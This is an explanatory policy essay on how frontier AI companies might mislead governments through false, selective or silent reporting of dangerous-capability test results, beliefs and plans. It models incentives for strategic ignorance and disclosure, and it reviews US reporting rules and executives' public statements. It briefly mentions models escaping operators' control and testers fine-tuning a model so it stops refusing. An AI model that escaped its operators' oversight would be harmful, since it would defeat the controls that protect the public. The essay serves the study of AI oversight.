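# Why AI developers may mislead governments about their views and safety practices, and how to get truthful reports from them

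## What governments need AI developers to tell them

Governments get most of their information about the risks of advanced AI models from the companies that build them. The most important of these companies are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. California and New York set the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations in training. Officials want to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, whether it could escape its operators' control, and what the company is doing about these risks. Both states use the term "catastrophic risk" for the gravest of them, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in one incident of a kind listed in the law.

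Officials use what AI developers tell them to decide whether to test a model themselves, restrict it, buy it or leave it alone. If that information is false, officials may well make the wrong decision through no fault of their own.

### What the developer knows and the government does not

A frontier developer has its unreleased models, test results, incident logs, and plans for the next training run. An official outside the company has only the released product and whatever the company chose to publish. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) describe an "inherent information deficit between industry and government". They contrast AI with aviation, where regulators can conduct sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology, and with finance, where regulators have privileged access to new products.

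The deficit is probably widest for models that a company runs only on its own premises. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, note that developers may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, to speed up their own research, while outside regulators see nothing of them. The work of checking safety claims falls largely to the companies themselves, or to evaluators under contract to test the final product. (An independent evaluator, in what follows, is any outside body that tests a developer's models or examines its safety practices.)

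The experts a government hires can test only the models they are given. Testing a model also won't reveal an email in which a manager cut the testing short, or the schedule for next spring's training run. The government must ask the developer for that information.

### Five kinds of statement

What a developer tells a government falls into five kinds, and they differ in what would make them false.

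- A statement of belief about risk conveys what the company or its leaders think could happen. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing is a recent case. It contains the warning, which Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, quotes, that its models' autonomous capabilities "could increase the potential for harm". A statement like this is false if the speaker does not hold the belief, whatever happens later.
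- A statement of plans covers what the company intends to do, such as the training runs it expects to start within six months. It is false if the company has no such intention when it speaks. A plan that changes afterwards was still a true plan, although the company may then owe an update.
- A statement about safety practices describes what the company does: who can reach the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which tests come before a release, who may stop one. It is false if the company does something else.
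- A test result gives what a model did and under which conditions. It can be false in either part.
- An incident report describes an event, such as a theft of weights or the use of a model in a cyberattack. Kolt and colleagues would include near misses, where the harm did not materialize. State law uses the term critical safety incident for the events that a developer must report.

A single sentence often mixes claims about beliefs, practices and test results. "We are confident the model is safe, because we test every version for biological risk" states a belief and a practice, and implies a test result without giving it. Anyone judging the sentence has to assess each part separately, because the developer may sincerely believe the model is safe without testing every version.

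AI developers' executives testify before legislatures, and their lobbyists send officials letters about bills. The companies also make filings required by statute and answer investigators' questions. Officials rely on documents the companies publish as well, chiefly system cards and safety frameworks. A system card is released with a model and describes its abilities, tests and safeguards. A safety framework is the company's policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does about them.

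Investigators choose their questions and can ask more when an answer lacks detail. The legislature decides in advance what a statutory filing must cover. But a company largely chooses what to discuss in a lobbying letter or a system card, so officials can infer much less from a missing topic there than from a missing answer on a form.

### Ways to mislead

A misrepresentation is a false statement, or a true one arranged or cut so that it creates a false belief. It is serious when it is material, meaning important enough to affect the decision of the person relying on it. For example, a wrong score on a weapons test is material, while a wrong date on a cover page usually isn't.

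The plainest way to mislead is to state something false. A misleading omission leaves out a fact, so that the rest gives a false picture. Selective emphasis includes the fact but puts it where few will notice it, or surrounds it with so much reassurance that readers discount it. Silence misleads when the company has a duty to speak, whether from a statute, an official's question or an earlier statement that the company now knows is wrong. Without such a duty, a company that stays silent leaves the government uninformed but has told it nothing untrue.

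An honest error can look like deception. Kolt and colleagues list misreporting among the main threats to any reporting scheme, and they include both inadvertent and deliberate mistakes because both leave the government with bad information. But the difference matters a great deal when a regulator is deciding what to do about the company. It depends on what the report's writers knew and whether they had reasonable grounds for what they wrote.

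Developers may also lawfully withhold trade secrets. A developer has good reasons to keep its training methods from competitors, and some test details would help an attacker. Kolt and colleagues suggest that an incident report to other developers could describe the hazardous use of a model and leave out its architecture, training methods, computing power and data. Such a report is incomplete but still gives a true picture, particularly if the company marks where it has left something out.

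The need for secrecy is also a better reason to withhold information from the public than from the government. When the Commerce Department published draft reporting rules for AI developers in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official gazette, it promised to treat every submission as confidential. It would have done so under a statute that bars publication unless the President finds secrecy contrary to the national defense. Under those terms, a company would have had little justification for withholding information from the department.

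### One test result, reported four ways

Suppose a developer tests a new model on 100 tasks that a person making a biological weapon would have to complete. One team makes little effort. It gives the model each task once, in plain words, with the usual safeguards on, and the model completes 5. A team that tries hard trains the model further so that it stops refusing (fine-tuning), connects it to planning software and specialist biology tools (scaffolding), and lets it attempt each task repeatedly. The model then completes 40.

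Both scores are correct, but they reflect different users. A casual user would get roughly 5, while a skilled and determined group would get closer to 40, especially if it had stolen the weights. Chance does not explain the gap. If the tasks are a fair sample of such work, the 95 percent confidence intervals are about 2 to 11 percent for the low score and about 31 to 50 percent for the high one. If the developer's safety framework also calls for stronger safeguards once a model completes 30 of the 100 tasks, the high score is plainly material.

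| Report | What the developer tells the agency | What the agency is likely to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | "The model completed 5 of 100 tasks with little effort from testers, and 40 of 100 after fine-tuning and with specialist tools." | The model needs stronger safeguards |
| False | "In all our tests the model never completed more than 5 of 100 tasks." | The model is well below the threshold |
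| Misleading | "In testing, the model completed 5 of 100 tasks." | The model is well below the threshold |
| Silent | Nothing about the test, in a filing that must include all such results | There was no test, or nothing of note came of it |

The misleading report does the same damage as the false one, even though every word of it is true, because a reader who sees only one score assumes it is the best available measure. Adding "under standard conditions" would hardly help, since an official has no reason to suspect that other conditions produced a score eight times as high.

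The developer could also mislead more subtly through selective emphasis. It could put the 5 percent result in the summary and the 40 percent result on page 90, under a heading such as "exploratory work". Or it could average the two rounds and report 22.5 percent, which is arithmetically correct and below the threshold but unlikely to describe any real attacker.

Small changes to the facts would put these reports in a different category. If a fault in the scoring software turned 40 into 4, and the company believed the 4 and corrected it on finding the fault, that is honest error. If the company gives both scores and states that it is withholding the wording of the tasks and the fine-tuning recipe, that is lawful withholding. The case is harder if the company never ran the demanding round, because its "5 of 100" may be everything it knows. If it skipped the round because it would have had to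 report the result, that is strategic ignorance, which a rule against false statements does not cover.

An official can catch the misleading report by asking how hard the testers tried. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers report biosecurity information that includes the size of the testing team, its members' skills, and the details of fine-tuning and scaffolding. Truthful answers about the result of 5 would show that it came from a weak test.

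### Federal reporting since 2023

The US government first got AI companies to promise to share information, then briefly required reports, and has since gone back to relying on promises. In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

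OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* gives the full text of the companies' commitments. The companies promised to red-team their models, which means attacking them on purpose to find flaws. They also promised to publish a report on each significant new public release, and to "work toward" sharing information about dangerous capabilities with governments and with one another. These promises applied only to models more powerful than any then available, and companies did not have to publish reports on models they kept for their own use. They could also leave out tests of dangerous capabilities if the results were not "responsible to publicly disclose". *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press story published by PBS, pointed out that nobody had settled who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. The companies later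 varied widely in how well they kept the commitments.

On October 30, 2023, President Biden made part of this compulsory through Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023). The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". It defined these as large, broadly trained models that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that could easily be modified to do so. Companies had to report their current and planned training, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights, the results of red-team tests, and any measures taken in response to those results. Until Commerce set its own technical definition, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

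The definition covered what a model could do after easy modification, so the 40 in the example above is more relevant to it than the 5. But until the government's standards institute wrote testing guidance, the order required companies to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence operations and self-replication. A company that had not run these tests therefore had no results to report. Kolt and colleagues also observed that the order did not specify precisely what information the reports must contain.

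Its legal basis was strong. The Defense Production Act, a law meant to keep US industry able to supply the national defense, lets the President demand reports, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony. The Commerce Department sent companies a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, and days later the White House announced that the government had used the act to compel reports from developers, "especially AI safety test results".

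In September 2024 Commerce proposed regular reporting. Every quarter, companies would report large training runs under way or planned for the next six months, and then answer the department's questions within 30 days. A company whose filing was incomplete would have 14 days to correct it. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. The proposed section set out no routine check on whether complete answers were true, though the act's inspection powers would have let officials investigate.

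On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked the order through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which listed 78 revocations. This did not change the Defense Production Act, but it removed the instruction that had led to both the survey and the proposed rule.

Since then, federal policy has relied on developers' consent. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to let the government examine new models, chiefly for their hacking abilities, for 30 days before other trusted partners get access. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the administration settled the terms with leading companies that August and kept the details private. They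 were still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Until the details are published, outsiders cannot tell what a participating developer has agreed to disclose, so they cannot tell whether it is breaking the agreement when it withholds information.

At the end of September, six companies signed another joint commitment, on internal controls and independent audits. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball found that no one had announced a way to enforce it. Developers' binding duties to report now come mainly from the laws of California, New York and the European Union.

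## When a rule rewards a false report

The developer in the example above has a reason to report the 5 and leave out the 40. Under its own framework, a score of 40 would require it to add safeguards, which cost money and delay the release. If a legislature attaches legal duties to the same score, the developer has even more reason to leave out the 40. Whether a false report then benefits the developer depends on how likely it is to be caught and what it would lose if it were.

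### The basic condition

Call the cost of telling the truth G. It includes the safeguards, the delay and any sales lost to competitors. Let p be the chance that someone catches the false report, F the fine, and L the developer's other losses when that happens, such as cancelled contracts, lawsuits and departing staff. A false report pays when

G > p(F + L)

Suppose, for illustration, that G is $40 million, p is 0.2, F is $1 million and L is $100 million. Lying then costs an average of 0.2 × $101 million, or $20.2 million, about half the cost of telling the truth. The break-even detection probability, above which a false report costs the developer more than it gains, is G/(F + L). Here that is 40/101, or about 0.40, so the authorities would have to catch false reports about twice as often before honesty became cheaper.

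The fine contributes almost nothing to this. If the developer stood to lose only the fine, even certain detection (p = 1) would not deter it, because it would pay $1 million and save $40 million.

| Change to the example | Average cost of lying | Break-even detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $20.2 million | 0.40 |
| Fine only, no other losses | $0.2 million | None |
| Other losses of $50 million | $10.2 million | 0.78 |
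| Fine of $100 million | $40 million | 0.20 |
| Developer must also install the $40 million safeguards once caught | $28.2 million | 0.28 |

In the original example, most of the deterrent comes from L, the term a regulator controls least. L depends on how customers and courts react, and they can react only to what they hear about. If the false report was confidential and the agency settles the matter quietly, L may be close to zero.

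The relevant p is also the developer's own estimate of the chance that an agency will both discover a violation and prove it. An agency may learn of the 40 and still struggle to show that "the model completed 5 of 100 tasks" broke any rule, because the sentence is true. Misleading reports therefore probably carry a lower expected penalty than outright lies.

A developer may still report truthfully when it would gain by lying, because many people tell the truth even when it hurts them, and a false report usually needs several people to go along with it. But whoever drafts the rule should know that where G is well above p(F + L), the government is relying on the developer's honesty.

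### Where the cost of telling the truth comes from

A developer that would have installed the safeguards anyway loses little by reporting truthfully. A rule adds to G when it attaches a burden to something the developer reports, and thresholds do this most sharply. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe how regulators use training compute to select models for capability evaluations, reporting duties and incident monitoring. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls the exemption for training runs below the threshold a key advantage. The exemption spares small companies, but a developer near the threshold can gain a lot by reporting a slightly lower number.

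Capability thresholds show the problem best. Suppose the duties begin at 30 tasks out of 100 and cost $40 million, and a model completes 31. The developer saves $40 million by lowering the score by two tasks. Sampling error on such a test is about nine tasks either way, so hardly anyone could tell the lowered score from the true one. If p is 0.02, the lie costs the developer about $2 million on average.

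A graduated rule would weaken this incentive. If each task above 10 added $1 million of safeguards, underreporting by two tasks would save only $2 million, about what the lie costs. A developer could still save $30 million by reporting 10 when the true score was 40, but a lie of that size is much easier to catch. However, a graduated rule is harder to write and to follow.

Governments use computing power as a proxy for a model's capabilities because often nobody knows those capabilities until after training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* acknowledges that regulating capabilities would be more direct. The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that GPT-5 took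 about 6.6 × 10^25 operations, which would place it above the European threshold and below the American ones.

Computing power is probably harder to lie about than a test score, because a large training run leaves traces in chip purchases, electricity bills and cloud contracts. *Certified Safe* (2024), a study of how a government might license frontier models, argues that under-reporting planned computing power is perhaps the least concerning form of evasion, because only a few data centers can handle such a run and those already had to report their location and capacity to the federal government. That reporting duty came from Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares three jurisdictions, including the European Union and the United States, and finds that all of them rely on figures that developers report themselves.

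A developer could also hide a training run by spreading it over many clusters, each too small to register under any current proposal. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* estimates that the hardware would cost about $31 million for the European threshold and $3.8 billion for California's. Nobody would spend $3.8 billion on hardware just to avoid a $40 million duty, even allowing for its resale value, whereas a developer can leave a test result out of a filing without buying any hardware.

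Developers can also stay under a compute threshold without lying. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Pistillo and Villalobos identify four ways to get frontier capabilities from a smaller training run: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more computing power when the model runs. The last could be especially effective. *Beyond Training* suggests that a capability needing 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts or reasons at length. The developer's filing would be accurate, but the government would still miss a model it wanted to know about.

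Delay can easily cost more than the safeguards themselves. If a new model would bring in $10 million a week and an admission would delay it by four weeks, G is $40 million before counting the cost of any fixes. G can also rise when officials punish a company for views they dislike.

A developer that reports honestly loses even more if its competitors don't have to report, or if they report falsely and get away with it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a theoretical model of competing laboratories, finds that when one of them slows down to the pace that would be best for all, the others slow only part of the way. The honest developer therefore loses time and also falls behind its competitors. A duty that binds every competitor equally should make G smaller, because no developer falls behind if all are delayed equally.

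Outside checks affect the other side of the inequality. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31. These auditors may well raise p, but *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* points out that under the commitment each laboratory still gains as much as before from speeding up, so G does not change.

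### Choosing not to know

A developer can often skip the test and so avoid both the cost of reporting a hazard truthfully and the risk of lying about it. Suppose it has yet to run the demanding round and sees a 30 percent chance that the round would reveal a hazard costing $40 million to fix. If the law makes it report and fix whatever it finds, running the test costs an expected 0.3 × $40 million, or $12 million, plus the cost of the test itself. Skipping the test costs nothing under the rule. The developer can then truthfully file that it knows of no such hazard, so p, F and L don't affect its decision.

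This is strategic ignorance, and a duty to disclose can make it worse. Suppose a clean result would be worth $10 million in sales to cautious customers. With no duty to report or fix anything, the developer has a 70 percent chance of a clean result it can advertise, and it can withhold a bad one. The test is therefore worth $7 million to the developer, minus the cost of running it. Under the duty, the same test is worth $7 million minus $12 million, a loss of $5 million.

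Developers also test for their own protection, since an undiscovered hazard may hurt them later. But they will count only their own losses. Suppose leaving a hazard in place has an expected cost of $25 million to the developer, from accidents and lawsuits, and $500 million to the public. If a fix would cost $40 million, the developer has no reason to make it, or to look for the hazard.

Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, model this problem for consumer products. Each firm decides whether to pay to find out how harmful its product is. If disclosure is voluntary, firms publish good results and hide bad ones, which makes information more valuable to them, so they investigate more than they would if they had to disclose everything. Either rule can be better for society, depending on whether the extra information firms gather under voluntary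 disclosure outweighs the bad results they hide. The problem disappears in the model under strict liability, where firms pay for all the harm they cause even if they were careful, because consumers who expect compensation don't care what firms disclose.

Economists don't all agree that the loss of testing is serious. In an earlier model, Shavell (1994) found that voluntary disclosure gives people too strong an incentive to gather information, and that requiring sellers to disclose is socially desirable (*Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*).

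The case for voluntary disclosure also looks weaker for catastrophic risks than for consumer products. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, its advantage is that buyers get more good news. A government worried about biological weapons mainly needs the bad news, which firms hold back when disclosure is voluntary. And strict liability can hardly make a company pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

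A better remedy is to require companies to run tests as well as report the results. Polinsky and Shavell note that if the government could perfectly control what firms investigate, a duty to disclose would not discourage them from investigating. In practice, that control is incomplete. They point out that US rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress manufacturers to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but not whether the smoke is toxic. An AI rule that names particular tests would leave similar gaps, but it would still improve on the interim terms of Executive Order 14110, which let companies choose the tests.

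### Why silence ought to give a company away

In 1981, two economists published versions of the argument that the government need only ban lying, not require disclosure. In Grossman's paper, *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, a merchant sells boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The merchant may stay silent about how many apples are in a box but may not lie about it. Buyers should then assume that an unlabeled box is empty, because a merchant with even three apples in it would have written "at least three" and charged more.

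The same reasoning applies to AI developers. Suppose three of them have tested their models on the 100 weapons tasks. Company A's model completed 10, B's completed 40 and C's completed 70. The regulator knows the three scores but not which company has which, and it imposes stricter safeguards on companies it believes have higher scores. Each company can prove its score or stay silent.

1. If all three stay silent, the regulator treats each as average, at 40. Company A is much safer than that, so it publishes its 10.
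2. The regulator now knows that the silent companies have the scores 40 and 70, and treats each as a 55. Company B publishes its 40 to avoid this.
3. Only C is left. The regulator knows that its score is 70, so C gains nothing by its silence.

Economists call this unraveling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, uses a regulator and a regulated firm as one example of what he calls a persuasion game. The regulator adopts "a strategy of extreme skepticism" and takes any gap in the evidence as a sign of very bad news, so the firm's best response is to disclose everything. This holds only if communication costs nothing and the regulator can detect that the firm is withholding something. Grossman also assumes that sellers do not lie and that anyone can check their statements for free.

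### Why companies can stay silent anyway

The condition most likely to fail with AI is that the regulator can tell when a company is withholding evidence. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why managers might withhold information even when competitors couldn't use it. In one of its explanations, as described in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), some companies have no evidence, and companies with bad evidence pretend to have none. A company that never ran a test can't prove that it didn't, though a company that ran one can prove what it showed.

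Suppose, then, that each developer has a 50% chance of never having run the test, and that those that have run it are equally likely to have scored 10, 40 or 70. A silent developer might be untested, in which case the regulator's best guess is 40, or it might be hiding a 70. Weighing these possibilities, the regulator should treat silence as a score of 47.5. Developers with a 10 or a 40 still do better by publishing. But a developer with a 70 now looks 22.5 points better by staying silent, and its silence makes untested developers look worse than they probably are.

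The gain shrinks as untested developers become rarer. The regulator should treat silence as 62.5 if one developer in ten has not run the test, and as 70 if every developer has run it. Mandatory testing therefore stops developers from choosing ignorance and prevents those with something to hide from using ignorance as an excuse.

When tests can be inconclusive, a developer again has an excuse for silence. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose quality test sometimes gives no clear answer. The seller announces good results and stays silent about bad ones, and the buyer can't tell whether silence means a bad result or an inconclusive one. Tests of dangerous capabilities are often open to dispute, so a developer could usually call a bad result inconclusive.

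Penalties for silence don't always help either. According to *Damages and Materiality* (2024), Dye later studied a seller who must pay damages if a court finds that the seller hid bad news, and concluded that higher damages can reduce disclosure. Buyers who expect compensation worry less about silence and pay more, which makes silence more attractive. This happens because the damages insure the buyer, so the effect should be weaker for a fine paid to the state. *Damages and Materiality* also describes a model by Schantl and Wagenhofer in which hiding bad news can damage a firm's reputation. In that model, firms disclose their best news and their very worst, and hide the rest. A regulator in that position would hear about disasters but miss moderately worrying results.

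Disclosure also costs money, which can stop unraveling partway. In the example of the three companies that have all run the test, suppose that each point of the regulator's estimate costs a company $1 million. After A has published, B can save $15 million by proving that its score is 40 and not 55. If outside validation, legal review and the exposure of trade secrets would cost it $20 million, B stays silent. C can then stay silent too, and the regulator will still estimate its score at 55. Kolt and colleagues' suggestion of leaving technical details out of incident reports would help by making honest reports cheaper.

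Regulators may also be too trusting when a developer stays silent. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), people played a simple disclosure game in which one player had private information and chose whether to reveal it. These players revealed good news and held back bad news. Many of the other players were not skeptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on what it had concealed. AI regulators get very little such feedback. Even a skeptical official may lack the legal power to restrict a model merely because its developer said nothing.

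### When rivals hear the warning

Grossman and Milgrom consider a single audience, but a public warning about a dangerous model also reaches the developer's competitors, who may take it as a sign that they are falling behind. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) begins with a case from April 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic restricted access to the model while helping defenders patch the flaws. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". A rival could easily have read the announcement as both a real warning and an advertisement of technical progress.

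Ding's model has two laboratories. One has just evaluated its own system and privately knows whether it has found proof of a dangerous capability, and whether its research has reached a milestone that puts it ahead. Ding assumes that advanced laboratories find such proof more often. A laboratory with proof can publish a warning or stay silent, and one without proof can only stay silent, so every warning is true. Preparing a warning takes resources, and the amount varies from case to case. After a warning is published, defenders take precautions that lower the chance of an accident harmful to both laboratories.

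The rival sees only whether there is a warning, then either keeps to its planned schedule or brings its next research push forward, which raises the risk of an accident. A warning confirms the danger, which makes rushing riskier, but it also means the sender is probably ahead, which makes catching up more valuable. In Ding's worked example, speeding up gains the rival 10 units if the sender is advanced and nothing if it isn't. Either way, the rival loses 2 units directly and 4 more from the added risk, so it gains overall by speeding up if the chance that the sender is advanced exceeds 60 percent. Among laboratories with proof of danger, 70 percent are advanced, so if all of them published, the rival would speed up after every warning.

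Not every laboratory publishes a warning, because a rival's acceleration hurts advanced laboratories more than others. Ding sets the loss at 3 units for an advanced laboratory, which has a valuable lead to protect, and at 1 unit for any other. If a warning is worth 4 units to the sender, counting the accidents it prevents and any reward, an advanced laboratory will publish only if preparing the warning costs less than about 2.2 units. Any other laboratory will publish if it costs less than about 3.4. So when two laboratories have the same evidence of danger, the more advanced one may stay silent while the other publishes.

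The rival understands this and treats a warning as weaker evidence of progress. In equilibrium, exactly 60 percent of warnings come from advanced laboratories, which leaves the rival indifferent between speeding up and not, and it speeds up after about 61 percent of warnings. If it sped up every time, so many advanced laboratories would stop sending warnings that speeding up in response to the remaining ones would no longer be worthwhile.

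A government might respond by paying laboratories to report. In Ding's model, a subsidy produces more warnings, but the rival also speeds up after a larger share of them. The table shows his example at increasing rewards. In every case, a laboratory's own interest in avoiding accidents is worth another 0.75 units, and the chance of an accident without any warnings is 3.6 percent.

| Reward for reporting (units) | Advanced laboratories that warn | Other laboratories that warn | Warnings after which the rival speeds up | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
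|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 5% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 11% | 18% | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 18% | 28% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 33% | 50% | 100% | +0.077 |

A modest reward roughly doubles the safety benefit, but a large one makes warnings do more harm than good. An official who looked only at the reports might never notice the change, because all the warnings are true at every level of reward. The share from advanced laboratories also stays at 60 percent in the first three rows and barely changes in the last.

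Without a reward, warnings always reduce risk in this model, because a laboratory that gains only a lower chance of accidents won't publish unless the precautions reduce risk more than a faster rival increases it. Warnings are no longer guaranteed to reduce risk if the laboratory also gains publicity or a legal safe harbor, or if much of the harm from racing falls on outsiders. When the return to reporting is very small, as in the first row, the model also allows an outcome in which nobody warns.

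A confidential channel works better. Ding lets laboratories choose between a public warning and sending the same proof privately to a smaller group of defenders, for the same reward. With the reward at 3.25, about a third of the advanced laboratories that report now do so privately. The rival speeds up after 8 percent of public warnings, down from 61 percent, and both types of laboratory report more often. The reduction in accident risk grows from 0.024 to 0.159 percentage points. This supports the kind of system that O'Brien, Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, in which developers report dangerous capabilities through a coordinated, confidential process.

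Confidentiality also has drawbacks. If the private channel reaches far fewer defenders, a system with only private reports can be less safe than one with only public warnings. Confidentiality may also shrink L, because customers can't punish a false report they never hear of. A drafter who chooses confidential reports to keep G down may therefore need higher fines or better checks to make up for the smaller L.

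Ding's results are theoretical, and the numbers are illustrative. The results depend on the rival believing it can still catch up. If the sender's lead were unbeatable, news of it would discourage the rival, and advanced laboratories would have a reason to speak up. Ding also assumes that a warning reveals nothing directly about performance, but Anthropic published benchmark results alongside its own warning.

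There are only hints in the public record about how rivals behave. OpenAI widened access to its cybersecurity program for trusted users shortly after Anthropic's announcement, but Ding finds no way to tell whether one caused the other. OpenAI has also said that it started a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. In that case, it was reacting to news of a rival's progress rather than to a safety warning.

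Medical devices provide better data, which suggest the opposite. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration ended a reporting exemption for some types of device and released 6 million previously withheld adverse event reports. Kao and Cunningham (2026), in *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation*, found that innovation in the affected markets then fell by 17 percent, mainly because firms reacted to information about their competitors' products. The new devices were more incremental, but safer and of higher quality. One likely reason rivals slowed down is that a record of device failures reveals hazards without suggesting that the manufacturer is ahead.

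To test the model on AI, researchers would need to see the findings that laboratories kept to themselves. Ding suggests comparing public warnings with confidential evaluation logs that laboratories must file with an oversight body or an outside evaluator. If he is right, the logs should show advanced laboratories withholding proven hazards more often than other laboratories do. Researchers could also study a switch between voluntary and compulsory reporting, provided technical progress did not prompt the switch and laboratories kept running the same tests. To measure the rival's response, they would have to compare the dates of its training runs with its schedule before the warning, and exclude purely defensive steps such as giving more security teams access to a model.

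## Judging statements about beliefs and plans

Every warning in Ding's model is true, but real executives can say what they like about the dangers of AI, and nobody else can see what they believe. An official who doubts a test result can ask for a second test, but can't check in the same way whether an executive who says "we think this could go badly wrong" believes it.

Beliefs also change. A chief executive who contradicts a statement from two years ago may be tailoring the story to a new audience, or may have learned something since. AI is developing quickly, so the second explanation is often plausible.

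Uncertainty makes statements about beliefs harder to judge. In a 2023 podcast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe between 10 and 25 percent. Someone who believes that can truthfully tell a safety conference that AI may be the greatest danger humanity faces and tell investors that things will probably turn out well. If things do turn out well, the estimate may still have been reasonable.

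People within a company may disagree about safety. David Robinson, formerly in charge of transparency for OpenAI's safety staff, resigned and then argued in The Atlantic that AI laboratories should operate like nuclear plants (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). Two days after that report, Stanciuc quoted OpenAI's chief executive as saying that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits (*Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, 2026). The two men may both be sincere. But the phrase "OpenAI believes" in a filing hides their disagreement, so an official should ask whose belief it is and whether the responsible staff share it.

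### A procedure

An investigator can still learn a good deal by taking these steps in order:

1. Collect the speaker's statements, with dates, and sort them by audience. If someone tells senators one thing and investors another in the same month, that is more suspicious than a change over several years.
2. Separate beliefs from policy preferences. "AI could cause human extinction" is a belief, and "Congress should license AI models" is a preference. A person can drop the second and keep the first, for example after losing confidence in the agency that would issue the licenses.
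3. Look for new evidence between the statements. A change of view that follows an alarming test is easier to accept than one that follows an election.
4. Compare conduct, including whether the company kept its earlier safety commitments. Costly acts tell more than cheap ones. A company that delays a profitable model because of a risk probably believes in the risk.
5. Look for internal documents, which usually become public only through litigation or an official investigation. They give the best evidence, but often arrive years late.

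The first two steps cost little and often clear up an apparent contradiction.

Plans are easier to judge than beliefs, because a real plan usually leaves traces in budgets, chip orders and board minutes. In May 2023, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the European Union's AI Act. He soon added that the company had no plans to leave. An investigator would ask whether anyone at OpenAI had worked out what leaving would involve. If nobody had, the threat to leave was probably a bargaining position.

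Some promises are even easier to judge. According to Stanciuc, Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI would give outside testers the same access as its staff. The testers can report whether they got it.

Forecasts with a date lie somewhere in between. Amodei wrote that same month that he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". Officials can check this forecast in September 2027, although the word "could" makes it harder to prove wrong.

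### Altman's statements from 2015 to 2026

Altman makes a good test case because he has talked about the subject for more than ten years, to very different audiences.

| Date | Audience | On the danger | On policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2015 | Readers of his blog | Superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" | Governments should regulate it, and companies should periodically show regulators what their systems can do |
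| May 2023 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee, under oath | His worst fear is that the industry will "cause significant harm to the world" | A new agency should license the most powerful systems |
| May 2025 | Senate Commerce Committee | The hearing dealt mainly with competition with China | A European-style requirement for prior government approval would be "disastrous" |
| September 2026 | Followers on X, then the United Nations | AI could outpace humanity's ability to control it | Congress should set consistent safety requirements, but OpenAI need not wait for them |
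| October 2026 | Politico | The world should accept some misuse, but not a serious loss of control | OpenAI and Anthropic still differ significantly on rules |

The 2015 quotation opens *Machine intelligence, part 1*, an essay by Altman. *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2* points out that he published it before OpenAI existed. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal read the quotation aloud and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman replied about jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying alongside him, then told the senators that he did not think unemployment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never said what was. Altman gave the answer in the table only after Marcus said this. He did not mention extinction, the subject of the sentence Blumenthal had read.

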